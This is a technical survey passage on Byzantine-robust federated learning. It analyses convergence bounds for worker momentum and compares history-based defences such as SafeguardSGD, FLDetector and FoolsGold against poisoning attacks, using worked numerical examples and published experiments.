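The theorem on worker momentum does not require a convex loss. It therefore promises only a point where the gradient is close to zero, which for a neural network need not be the best model. All honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, every client takes part in each of the T rounds, and the server may use any rule that passes the test with constant c. Leaving out constant factors, the average over all rounds of the expected squared gradient is then at most of order

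√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) ).

The proof starts from what can happen to the loss in one round. Let m̄ be the mean of the honest momenta and m̂ the server's aggregate. The expected change in the loss is at most

−(η/2)‖∇f‖² + η‖m̄ − ∇f‖² + η‖m̂ − m̄‖².

The first term is the progress from following the gradient. The second measures how far the honest mean is from the true gradient, because of remaining noise and old gradients. The third is the effect of the attackers, which the robust rule limits to cδρ². Momentum brings ρ² down from 2σ² to about 2σ²(1 − β) after the start-up period, and 1 − β is proportional to the step size. If we write Δ for the initial excess loss and sum over all rounds, the average squared gradient is at most of order

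Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²(1/n + cδ).

Increasing the step size η shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√T, which gives the rate in the theorem if we treat L, Δ and c as constants. Without momentum, the attackers' contribution would be of order cδσ², with no factor of η, so smaller steps would not reduce it and the error would stop falling at that level.

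The factor σ²/T makes the error go to zero as training continues, which the lower bound rules out for permutation-invariant algorithms. This factor is under a square root, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the squared gradient. The step size and 1 − β must also halve, so the operator has to choose the length of training before choosing β.

The 1/n term shrinks as clients are added. Without attackers it is the only term left, and the rate is the best possible for SGD, so the defence slows training by at most a constant factor. The δ term comes from the attackers, and adding clients does not reduce it. With 25 honest clients the sum is 0.04. If 5 of the 25 are Byzantine, it is 0.24, and reaching the same accuracy takes about six times as many rounds. Going from 25 to 1,000 clients with the same share of attackers lowers the sum only to 0.201, which reduces the rounds by a sixth, whereas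 without attackers the same increase would make training 40 times faster.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* extends this argument to Muon, an optimiser whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is. The bound guarantees progress only while the aggregated momentum differs from the true gradient by at most half the true gradient's length. Errors near the end of training are therefore more serious than in SGD, where the steps shrink with the gradient.

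### Whether a better rate is possible

Lower bounds from 2025 and 2026 show that there is little room for improvement without further assumptions. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, asked how many stochastic gradients any method must compute to bring the length of the gradient down to ε, apart from an error caused by differences in the clients' data that never disappears. For non-convex losses, the noise alone requires a number of order

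(LΔσ²/ε⁴) · (1/n + δ),

if we leave out a constant that depends on the aggregation rule and assume that δ is not close to one. Solving the 2021 rate for T gives the same dependence on ε, n and δ. Neither the slow 1/√T decline nor the δ term is thus an accident of the proof. In their comparison of published methods, Shi and colleagues found that the guarantees for momentum with robust rules matched the bound in its main terms but had some extra ones. They removed the extra terms, up to logarithmic factors, with new methods based on variance reduction and Nesterov's acceleration.

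The faster T^(−2/3) rate of the corrected momentum is consistent with this lower bound. The rate relies on each batch's gradient changing smoothly as the model changes, while the lower bound covers problems where only the average gradient changes smoothly.

Ruan and colleagues separated the effect of momentum from that of the robust rule. Under a robust rule alone, noise causes a permanent error. With worker momentum, this error instead falls as 1/√T, or as 1/T if the squared gradient norm is always at least proportional to the excess loss, as it is for strongly convex losses. Momentum does not improve the rate, because the part of the error that fell without it already fell as 1/√T. It also does not remove the error due to heterogeneity.

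### Distributed momentum and RESAM

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed using momentum in this way before Karimireddy and colleagues, and independently of them. They called it distributed momentum in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), the conference version of their 2020 paper. They started from a weakness in the earlier guarantees, which hold only if the noise is small compared with the length of the gradient. They called the size of the noise relative to the gradient the variance-norm ratio, and proved that momentum at the clients reduces it. In the running example, the standard deviation is 10 times the gradient at w = 1, and momentum with β = 0.99 lowers that to 0.7 times. They did not prove that training converges. Since the gradient shrinks towards zero during training, any fixed β will eventually leave the ratio too high.

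Most of their evidence was experimental. They tested six defences against the two standard attacks in 736 configurations, running each five times. Where an attack had reduced accuracy by at least 20%, momentum always raised the best accuracy, and in more than 60% of these configurations it recovered at least 20%. This is a large effect, but in up to two fifths of these configurations most of the lost accuracy may not have been recovered.

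Karimireddy and colleagues added the convergence proof, under the usual assumption that the noise has finite variance. Farhadkhani and colleagues then extended the proof to more rules and more attackers with a framework called RESAM ("resilient averaging of momentums"). A rule qualifies if, for every group of n − f inputs, the distance between its output and the group's mean is at most λ times the group's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two members. This condition involves no probabilities, so it only needs to be checked once for each rule. Krum (in a slightly modified form), the trimmed mean and both medians satisfy it whenever fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, and they all converge with worker momentum.

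Their proof describes the choice of β as a trade-off. A larger β reduces the drift, which is the distance between each honest client's momentum and the honest mean, but increases the deviation, which is the distance between that mean and the true gradient. They tracked the loss plus a multiple of the squared deviation, because tracking the loss alone was not enough to control both. They set 1 − β to about 12L times the step size, and the factor of 12 is close to the 8 in the earlier proof.

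The wider coverage comes with a weaker rate. The bound contains 1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f) instead of 1/n + δ. The best rule they analysed, minimum diameter averaging, finds the n − f inputs that lie closest together and averages them. Its λ is 2f/(n − f), twice the smallest possible value. The second term is 5 with 5 Byzantine clients out of 25, and 50 with 50 out of 250, so the guarantee gets worse as the group grows, even when the Byzantine fraction stays the same. This happens because the definition uses the largest distance between two members of a group, which tends to increase with the group's size, whereas the test of Karimireddy and colleagues uses the typical distance. Minimum diameter averaging is also slow, because it has to compare 53,130 possible groups when 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine, and about 4.5 million when 11 are.

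### The experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum in the same CIFAR-10 set-up as before, with 25 clients. They compared β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99 for Krum, the two medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping, which used a radius of 100 and a single pass per round. Besides the two standard attacks, they tested one in which attackers flip bits in their messages and one in which attackers train on wrong labels. Eleven clients were Byzantine under inner-product manipulation, and either 5 or 11 under the other attacks.

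Momentum generally helped every rule, and a larger β made training more stable. Centred clipping was the best rule in almost all cases, and against the two standard attacks it nearly matched the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers. However, each configuration had only about two runs, so small differences between the rules mean little.

The choice of attacks may also have favoured centred clipping. In the inner-product test, the 11 attackers sent −0.1 times the honest mean. The plain average of all 25 vectors would be (14 − 1.1)/25, or about 0.52 times the honest mean, which still points in the right direction. Any rule that stays close to the average will do well against this attack, while a median can fail badly. Karimireddy and colleagues ran plain averaging only with 14 honest clients and no attackers, so we cannot tell how much of the success came from clipping.

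A test of the rule's settings raises a similar doubt. Without momentum, the final accuracy hardly changed across radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, or across one, three and five passes. The paper presents this as evidence that the rule is easy to tune. But a radius of 1,000 clips far less than one of 0.1, so clipping probably contributed little to the accuracy in that test.

Farhadkhani and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, with more than 7,500 training runs. On CIFAR-10 they used 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and a batch size of 50. With β = 0.99, the rules that meet their condition reached about the same accuracy under all four attacks as training without an attack. Without momentum, the *A Little Is Enough* attack could still reduce accuracy severely. Momentum did not always help rules that fail the condition. One such rule, which discards the longest vectors, did equally badly on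 CIFAR-10 with β = 0 and β = 0.99.

In these studies, every client computed one gradient per round, without the local steps of federated averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues tested centred clipping on MNIST with 1, 2, 8 and 32 local steps and no attackers, and found that more steps gave faster training and better accuracy.

### Objections to centred clipping

The proved constants for centred clipping are far too large to be useful. The theorem has c = 4000 and covers at most 10% Byzantine clients. With 20 clients, 2 of them Byzantine, 1/n + cδ is about 400, compared with 0.05 without attackers, so the guarantee would require about 8,000 times as many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constants, and their experiments went well with 20% or more Byzantine clients. The convergence theorem also holds for other rules, and RESAM covers any Byzantine share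 below one half. The weakness is therefore limited to the guarantee for centred clipping, and worker momentum does not depend on that guarantee.

The proof also doesn't cover the algorithm that people run. The result for a single pass assumes that the starting guess is independent of the honest inputs. With β = 0.99, however, each client's new momentum is 99% its old momentum, which the server used to compute the guess in the previous round. The full proof avoids this problem by splitting the clients into two groups, one to find a guess and the other to refine it. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a technicality and expect the simpler version, without the split, to have similar guarantees, but left the proof to future work. Independence assumptions can matter. For example, Islamov and colleagues point out that the published rate of DP-BREM, a private and robust method, contradicts a known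 lower bound because its analysis treats the clients' momenta as independent and identically distributed.

The radius is harder to choose than the experiments suggest. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the theory requires the operator to know σ and to have a guess with a known error. Their own theorem also uses σ to set the step size, which weakens the objection, but an operator has to tune a step size anyway, and the radius is an extra setting. In theory, the radius also depends on δ. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, regard this as a serious drawback because the server does not know how many clients are Byzantine.

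The theoretical radius can also be too large to help. With a tenth of the clients Byzantine and a good guess, the formula in the proof gives a radius of about 10.5ρ. In the running example at β = 0.99, ρ is about 1, which makes the radius about 10.5. The attackers' value of −9 is only 10 away from the honest mean, so the server would not clip it.

The radius should also change with β. In the theory, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the honest momenta, which falls by a factor of about 3 when β rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Karimireddy and colleagues scaled it in proportion to 1 − β, so it fell by a factor of 10 over the same range. Their radius of 100 was equivalent to 10 at β = 0.9 and 1 at β = 0.99. Farhadkhani and colleagues kept the radius at 5 for every β in their CIFAR-10 tests. Raising β to 0.99 protected centred clipping against *A Little Is Enough*, but when attackers trained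 on wrong labels, centred clipping did well at β = 0.9 and much worse at β = 0.99. The fixed radius may explain part of this difference.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) showed that attackers who take the remembered centre, the previous aggregate, into account can get past the clipping and lower test accuracy by up to 33%. The paper also proposed a modified defence that withstood the attack in its tests and needed about the same amount of computation.

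Murata and colleagues kept worker momentum but replaced clipping with a screening test that needs neither a centre nor the value of δ. The server keeps a client's momentum only if at least half of all the momenta lie within a radius τ of it, and averages those it keeps. On the five numbers above with a radius of 0.5, each honest value has all four honest values within the radius and −9 has only itself, so the output is exactly 1.0, compared with 0.86 for centred clipping with the same radius. The server must still know roughly how much noise there is and how much clients' data differ, because too small a radius would exclude honest clients. Attackers who stay within the radius also keep their full weight in the average, so this defence too relies on momentum to keep the radius small.

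## Defences that keep a running record on each client

Worker momentum limits how far attackers can shift the model in a round, but it doesn't identify them, so they keep sending updates until training ends. Other defences use history to find the attackers. The server adds each report to a record on the client that sent it, and if the record looks suspicious, it excludes the client or gives its updates less weight. Because the server links each client's updates across rounds, the lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms does not apply.

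### Adding up a client's gradients

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) proposed ByzantineSGD. The server adds up all the gradients that a client has sent since training began and compares the total with the other clients' totals. Honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and compute each round's gradients at the same model, so their totals differ only because of noise.

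This noise grows slowly. Let X_k be the error in an honest client's gradient in round k, meaning the difference from the true gradient. The errors are not independent, because an early error changes the model at which the client computes its later gradients. But whatever happened before round k, the expected value of X_k is zero. A sum of such errors is called a martingale. When we expand the squared length of the sum, each product of errors from two different rounds has an expected value of zero, which leaves only the squares:

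E‖X₁ + … + X_t‖² = E‖X₁‖² + … + E‖X_t‖² ≤ tσ².

After t rounds, an honest client's total is typically off by at most σ√t, while an attacker's steady push adds up in proportion to t. However small the push is, its total eventually exceeds the honest client's typical error.

In the running example, the honest gradients have a standard deviation of 10 and the attackers always send a value 10 below the honest mean. Suppose the server bans a client once its total after t rounds is more than four standard deviations, or 40√t, from the total expected of an honest client.

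| Reports | Typical error of an honest total | Threshold | Error of an attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 16 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 25 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

The attacker reaches the threshold at its 16th report and crosses it at the 17th. In practice the server does not know the correct total and must use something like the median of the clients' totals. If a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, they pull that median slightly towards themselves, which delays the crossing to the 19th report. A weaker push takes much longer to detect. Attackers that push by z standard deviations per round reach the threshold after about (4/z)² reports, which is 400 for a push of 0.2.

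With this threshold, fewer than one honest client in 100 would be banned by chance over 10,000 rounds. ByzantineSGD is designed to ban none, so it needs a wider margin. Alistarh and colleagues assume that no honest gradient is ever further than V from the true one. An inequality that Iosif Pinelis proved in 1994 then limits the probability of a large total error, regardless of the number of parameters. It leads to a threshold of

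4V √(T · ln(16nT/p)),

where T is the planned number of rounds and p is the acceptable probability of failure. For 100 clients, 10,000 rounds and a p of 1%, the threshold is about 1,840V, so an attacker who pushes by V per round can send about 1,840 reports before crossing it. The threshold is the same in every round. If it grew with √t instead, the attacker would cross it after about 340.

ByzantineSGD removes a client permanently once it crosses the threshold, and training continues without a restart. To bring the excess loss of a smooth convex problem below ε, it needs a number of rounds of order

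1/ε + 1/(nε²) + δ²/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first two terms are the usual cost of SGD without attackers. Alistarh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the δ² term.

### Why the proof needs a convex loss

Attackers who stay below the threshold remain in the average, so the proof has to show that they do little harm. It relies on a property of convex losses: the excess loss at a model w_k is at most the inner product of the gradient there with w_k − w\*, where w\* is the best model. If an attacker's gradient in round k has an error e_k, the damage to this bound is the sum of e_k · (w_k − w\*) over all rounds. The server does not know w\*, but the sum can be split into two parts:

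Σ e_k · (w_k − w\*) = Σ e_k · (w_k − w₁) + (Σ e_k) · (w₁ − w\*).

The last part is small if the sum of the attacker's errors is small, which the server can check from the total of that client's gradients. For the other part, the server keeps a second total for each client. At each step, it adds the inner product of the client's gradient and the model's displacement from its starting point, w_k − w₁. A client whose totals both stay close to the medians cannot have done much damage.

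The argument does not bound the damage for neural networks, because their loss is not convex. At a poor local minimum the gradient is zero, so the inner product is too, but the excess loss may be large.

The failure also occurs in practice. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that defeats ByzantineSGD on ResNet-20. The threshold allows for the noise of a whole training run, and attackers can use up that allowance in a short burst. In the test, 4 of 10 clients sent their gradients multiplied by −5 for five passes through the data and behaved honestly otherwise. The server could not tell their totals from honest ones. A burst in the first half of training made the model's parameters diverge within one pass. A burst near the end reduced accuracy to 11% within two passes, and accuracy never recovered above 40%.

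### SafeguardSGD

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proposed SafeguardSGD, in which the server keeps two running totals of each client's gradients, one over a short window and one over a longer window, and resets each total to zero when its window ends. In each round, the server finds a client whose total is close to those of more than half of all clients and uses that total as the centre. It then removes any client whose short or long total is too far from the centre and averages the new gradients of the remaining clients. The distance thresholds grow with the square root of the window length.

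The windows replace the convexity argument. Over a short enough period, the gradient changes roughly in proportion to how far the model has moved, and the attackers' share of that movement is the sum of their past errors. Limiting this sum therefore limits the damage within the window. The approximation holds for about 1/η rounds, where η is the step size, so the short window is set to that length.

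The longer window is for saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The theorem promises an approximate local minimum, at which the gradient is no longer than ε and the loss curves downwards by at most √ε in any direction. With high probability, a constant fraction of the models visited meet this condition after a number of rounds of order

(δ² + 1/n) · d/ε⁴,

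where d is the number of parameters. With millions of parameters this is a very weak promise. If we ask only for a small gradient, as the theorem on worker momentum does, one window is enough and the factor d disappears. With 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, δ² + 1/n is 0.08, compared with 0.24 for the δ + 1/n of worker momentum. The better rate depends on a stronger assumption about the noise.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients, 4 of them Byzantine. The short window covered one pass through the data, about 500 rounds, and the long window covered six passes. Training on the honest gradients alone gave an accuracy of 91.7%.

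| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Best of the other rules | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough*, 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8% | 33.4% | all |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 70.9% | all |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 79.3% | none |
| Training on wrong labels | 92.4% | 91.7% | none |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 74.5% | none |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 33.4% | 1, 2 and 4 in three runs |

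The other rules were the two medians, Krum, and Zeno, which scores each gradient on a small sample of data. They are a weak baseline, because plain averaging reached 81.4% against fully reversed gradients, better than any of them.

SafeguardSGD caught every attacker using *A Little Is Enough* within 150 rounds, and the martingale argument explains why. If each of the d parameters has noise of variance s², then after t rounds the squared distance, in units of ds², is about 2t between two honest totals and about t + (0.3t)² between an honest total and an attacker's. After one round, attackers are closer to an honest client than other honest clients are, as in the earlier analysis of Krum. After 100 rounds, the squared distances are 200 and 1,000, so an attacker should be about 2.2 times as far from an honest client as another honest client is. At round 100, Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured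 distances of 5.3 to 6.3 between honest clients and at least 12.5 between honest clients and attackers.

The most damaging attack was scaled to stay just below the thresholds. It lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10, and from 68% to 60% on the harder CIFAR-100. A slightly stronger version did less damage on CIFAR-10 because the server began to detect the attackers.

### Rare large errors and second chances

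SafeguardSGD, like ByzantineSGD, assumes that honest noise is bounded. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that it is enough for large noise values to be as rare as in a normal distribution. Worker momentum assumes only that the noise has finite variance. The difference matters when the server bans a client for crossing the threshold once, because a single large noise value could then get an honest client banned.

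Suppose an honest gradient is usually exact but is off by 1,000 in one draw out of 10,000. Its standard deviation is still 10. One such draw in the first 625 rounds takes a client's total outside the 40√t threshold, and about 5 of the 80 honest clients in the running example would be banned this way. With worker momentum at β = 0.99, the same draw shifts the client's message by 10, and that shift halves every 69 rounds.

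A permanent ban also removes clients with a temporary fault. SafeguardSGD can instead readmit every client at the end of each long window, and the guarantee still holds because it depends only on what happens within a window. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this version against *A Little Is Enough* and found that accuracy stayed high. Attackers can resume after each readmission, but if the server always caught them within 150 rounds, they would be active for at most 5% of a 3,000-round window.

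Attackers who stop just below the threshold are harder to defend against, because their allowance resets with each new window. With the 40√t threshold, they can push by a total of 400 in a window of 100 rounds, or 4 per round, but by only 0.4 per round in a window of 10,000. If a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, the model settles at 0.8 with the shorter window and at 0.08 with the longer one, compared with 2 without a defence. Long windows limit steady pushes but allow larger bursts, while short windows do the opposite, which is a practical reason to use both.

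### FLDetector: comparing an update with a prediction

Several other defences keep records without a proof that training converges. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, test whether a client's updates are consistent with one another. If an honest client computes its gradient on the same data in every round, the gradient should change only because the model has changed. The server can therefore predict it:

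predicted update = previous update + Ĥ · (change in the model),

where Ĥ estimates the curvature of the loss, that is, how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. The server computes one estimate for all clients from the last ten changes in the model and in the combined update.

A client's score for the round is the distance between its predicted and received updates, divided by the sum of all clients' distances. The server averages each client's scores over ten rounds and tests whether the averages fall into more than one group. If they do, it divides the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

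Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector with 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 300 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. They made 28% of the clients malicious, and every client sent an update in every round. On FEMNIST, FLDetector found all the attackers in every test. It flagged few honest clients when the server used Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, but up to 20% of them when the server used plain averaging. When attackers started at round 50, the server identified them at about round 60.

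The method misses an attacker who sends the same vector every time, because such an attacker is perfectly consistent. In the running example with the model held still, an attacker who always sends −9 has a distance of 0, while gradient noise gives an honest client an average distance of about 11, so the server would remove the honest clients. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that honest clients compute exact gradients on all their data. Their theorem also requires clients to have similar data, and it covers only attackers who reverse their gradients.

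Such a reversal occurred in a test of a simplified version, which used the previous update as the prediction and ignored the curvature. On MNIST with Krum, against the *A Little Is Enough* attack, this version flagged 97% of the honest clients and none of the attackers. The full method made no mistakes in the same test, so its success there depended on a good estimate of the curvature.

Later studies have found FLDetector less reliable. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that it failed to identify attackers accurately in many cases, and attributes this to differences between the clients' data. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) proposes a rival method, FLANDERS, which did better than FLDetector and, when 20% of clients were malicious, identified exactly the malicious clients in all but one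 attack setting. The paper also points out that FLDetector misses the first malicious update from a previously honest client. This happens because FLDetector averages over ten rounds, so one bad round counts for only a tenth.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when some attackers plant backdoors while others try to reduce overall accuracy. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) still predicts each update but estimates the curvature separately for each client. This should most help clients whose loss differs from the average, because a single shared estimate is least accurate for them.

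### FoolsGold: looking for clients that are too alike

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defence against sybils, which are many fake clients controlled by one attacker. Sybils share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. FoolsGold therefore treats too much similarity between clients as suspicious, whereas most robust rules treat similarity as a sign of honesty.

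The server adds up each client's past updates and compares every pair of totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle. Each client's weight depends on its highest similarity to any other client. With the standard settings, a client keeps its full weight if that similarity is below about 0.38 and loses all of it above about 0.62.

An honest client may happen to resemble a sybil. To protect it, the server compares each client's highest similarity to any other client. For each pair, it then reduces the similarity score of the client whose highest similarity is lower. For example, suppose an honest client's highest similarity is 0.5, to a sybil whose own highest similarity is 0.98, to a near-copy of itself. The server multiplies the honest client's 0.5 by 0.5/0.98, which gives 0.26, and the honest client keeps its full weight instead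 of half.

FoolsGold does not require an honest majority. In one test on MNIST with 10 honest clients, it stopped 990 sybils from making the model read the digit 1 as 7. Without a defence, two sybils among 10 honest clients were enough to make the model misread 96% of the 1s.

These results are little evidence of the value of history, because Fung and colleagues switched it off in most of their experiments and compared only the current updates. They tested the history separately, against five sybils that trained on one image at a time, which made their individual updates noisy. The attack succeeded only when the history was off.

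FoolsGold fails against a single attacker because there is no accomplice sending similar updates. In one such test, it penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a rule such as MultiKrum, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of sybils at the same time.

Two sybils can also disguise their similarity by adding opposite noise to their updates, which cancels in the average. FoolsGold counters this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output. Sybils can instead track how similar their updates are and send a harmful one only when the similarity is low enough. This reduces each sybil's influence, and with the most cautious setting tested, the attacker would need at least 10 sybils for every honest client with relevant data. An attacker may still manage this if fake clients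 are easy to create.

FoolsGold is also limited by the number of client pairs. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server needs memory for all their models. Going from 50 clients to 10,000 raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to about 50 million. FoolsGold is still a standard point of comparison, and *XFED* (2026), which proposes an attack by non-colluding clients, lists it among the state-of-the-art defences.

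### Adaptive Federated Averaging: counting good and bad rounds

The algorithm in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) stores much less about each client. In each round, it compares every update with the weighted average and discards those whose similarity to it is unusually low or high. It repeats this until no more updates stand out, then gives a good mark to each client whose update survives and a bad mark to the others.

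The marks feed a hidden Markov model, which treats the client's reliability as an unknown probability and estimates it from the observed marks. The calculation is simple. If a client starts with a notional a good and a bad marks, its estimated reliability after g good and b bad ones is

(a + g)/(2a + g + b).

The server multiplies the client's weight in the average by this number. It blocks the client once there is more than a 95% probability that its true reliability is below one half. With a = 2, blocking a client takes five bad marks in a row. Muñoz-González and colleagues report that the method was more robust than MultiKrum and the coordinate-wise median on four datasets and took less computation. The method also works when only some clients report, since the server leaves the records of the rest unchanged.

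The server gives old marks full weight, so a client with 100 good marks could collect about 125 bad ones before the server blocked it. This weakness is limited, because the server would still discard each of those updates in the round it arrived. A time-coupled attack is more serious, because each mark comes from a test of a single round. An attacker whose push is too small to fail that test gets a good mark every time, and its estimated reliability rises from 0.5 towards 1. The record then increases the attacker's influence, whereas in ByzantineSGD the same small pushes would add up to evidence against it.

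In *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, Gupta et al. (2022) combine long and short records of each client's gradients in a method called MUD-HoG. They also try to distinguish malicious clients from unreliable ones, and report success with up to 47.5% malicious and 10% unreliable clients.

### Exclusion compared with momentum

Worker momentum and SafeguardSGD's short window need memory of about the same length. In their proofs, both cover a number of rounds proportional to 1/η. But momentum includes old gradients in the update, which can make the model overshoot. SafeguardSGD uses old gradients only to identify Byzantine clients and updates the model with fresh ones. Its server has to store at least one model-sized vector per client. For 100 clients and a model of a million parameters, that is about 400 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

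A banned attacker has no further influence, whereas momentum leaves attackers a small influence in every round. Exclusion works best against attackers who push hard enough to be caught; like momentum, it only limits the damage from those who stay below the threshold. The server also needs time to gather evidence, and even the 17 reports in the running example are far more than the roughly two that the average contributing phone sent in Gboard's training.

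Mistakes do more harm when a defence excludes clients. A median that ignores an honest client in one round can use its gradient in the next, but a banned client's data are lost for the rest of the run or window. Bans can also undermine the defence itself. SafeguardSGD's centre must be close to more than half of the original clients. If 4 of 10 clients are Byzantine, the rule needs all 6 honest ones, so a single wrongful ban would leave it without a valid centre unless an attacker stayed close to the honest clients.

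Removing honest clients can do little harm when other clients hold similar examples. In a test on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation and the *A Little Is Enough* attack, FLDetector removed 26 of the 28 attackers but also about 11 of the 72 honest clients. Test accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 65.8% for training on all the honest clients, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 2%. Removing those 11 clients would have done much more harm if no other client had held similar examples.

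## Honest clients whose data differ

The proofs for ByzantineSGD, SafeguardSGD and worker momentum assume that honest clients all draw their data from the same distribution. An honest client then looks unusual only by chance, and the effect fades as its record grows. An honest client whose data come from a different distribution looks unusual in every round, and so does a time-coupled attacker, so a longer memory does not help the server tell them apart.

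### What averaging over time leaves behind

Worker momentum reduces noise but not the lasting differences between clients. Suppose that there is no noise, but half the honest clients have true gradients 10 above the mean and half have true gradients 10 below it. The standard deviation of their momenta then stays at 10 for every β. With noise as well, and the model held still, the variance of the honest momenta settles at

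σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β) + ζ²,

and only the first term depends on β. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fixing by Mixing* that the variance stays within a small constant multiple of this sum when the model moves.

Running records have the same weakness. With the 40√t threshold from the previous section, the server would ban an honest client whose true gradient lies 10 from the mean about as soon as it would ban an attacker that shifts its gradient by 10 each round.

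In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) measured how differences in clients' data affect the benefit of momentum. They trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of which used the *A Little Is Enough* attack, and the server took a plain average. Momentum raised accuracy from 51% to 79% when the clients had similar data, but only from 14% to 24% when the data differed strongly. Random guessing gives 10%.

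### Copying an honest client

Suppose that in every round ten honest clients send +1 and ten send −1, so their mean is 0. If five attackers copy a client that sends +1, then 15 of the 25 messages are +1. Krum and both medians therefore return +1 in every round, while the plain average is 0.2.

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in their bucketing paper, the attackers use roughly the first pass through the data to find the direction in which the honest messages vary most. They then copy an honest client whose messages lie far out in that direction. A server might notice identical messages, but it could not tell the original from the copies, and the attackers could add a little noise to hide the match.

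Karimireddy and colleagues ran two tests on MNIST, both without momentum. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the clients, so each client held only one or a few digits. The first test had no attackers, and each digit was about half as common as the one before. In the second, all digits were about equally common and 5 of 25 clients were mimics. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with and without bucketing in groups of two.

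| Rule | Rare digits, no attackers | Same, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When the clients had similar data, every rule reached at least 97% accuracy in the first test and 90% in the second, even without bucketing. The drops in accuracy therefore come from the differences between clients. In the first test, the three most common digits made up about 87% of the data, so the models trained with the medians had learned little beyond those digits.

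Plain averaging did best against the mimics, because five copies raise one client's weight in the average to only 6/25. Centred clipping did almost as well, possibly because it clipped little.

### Bucketing

Bucketing, the fix from the first section, randomly groups messages into buckets of s and applies the robust rule to the bucket averages. The groups change every round, so the rule is less likely to exclude the same clients each time. However, a single Byzantine client can corrupt the average of its whole bucket. With 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, up to 5 of the 13 buckets (38%) are contaminated when s = 2, and up to 5 of 9, a majority, when s = 3.

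Both effects appear in the example with +1 and −1. If the five attackers copy a client that sends +1, the median of the buckets is 0 in about 98% of rounds. If they send +100, the median is +1 in about 63% of rounds, because many of the values above the median now come from contaminated buckets. Without bucketing, the median would be +1 in every round in both cases.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

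Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over the shuffles. In an unlucky round, the server may group similar messages together, which leaves the spread as large as before. Attackers can do the most damage in such rounds.

Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. If f of the n clients are Byzantine, the server replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. If the rule's worst ratio of squared error to honest variance was κ, the new ratio is at most

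8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

With 5 attackers among 1,000 clients, the factor in front is 0.04. This factor reduces the error to the best possible order for rules such as Krum and the medians, whose κ does not shrink when attackers are few.

With 5 attackers among 25 clients, the factor is 2 and the bound does not guarantee any improvement. In the example, mixing followed by the median gives 0 if the attackers send +100, because no honest message has theirs among its 20 nearest. If the attackers copy a client that sends +1, the result is 0.5. If they send a value just under 3, their messages still count as neighbours of those from clients that send +1, and the result is almost 1, about as bad as the median alone.

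In experiments, mixing did better than this example suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with momentum of 0.9 and very different data across 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine. They tried five attacks and reported each rule's accuracy under the most damaging one. Krum reached 10% alone, 36% with bucketing and 70% with mixing. The geometric median reached 58% alone, 40% with bucketing and 75% with mixing. These figures are the highest accuracy at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

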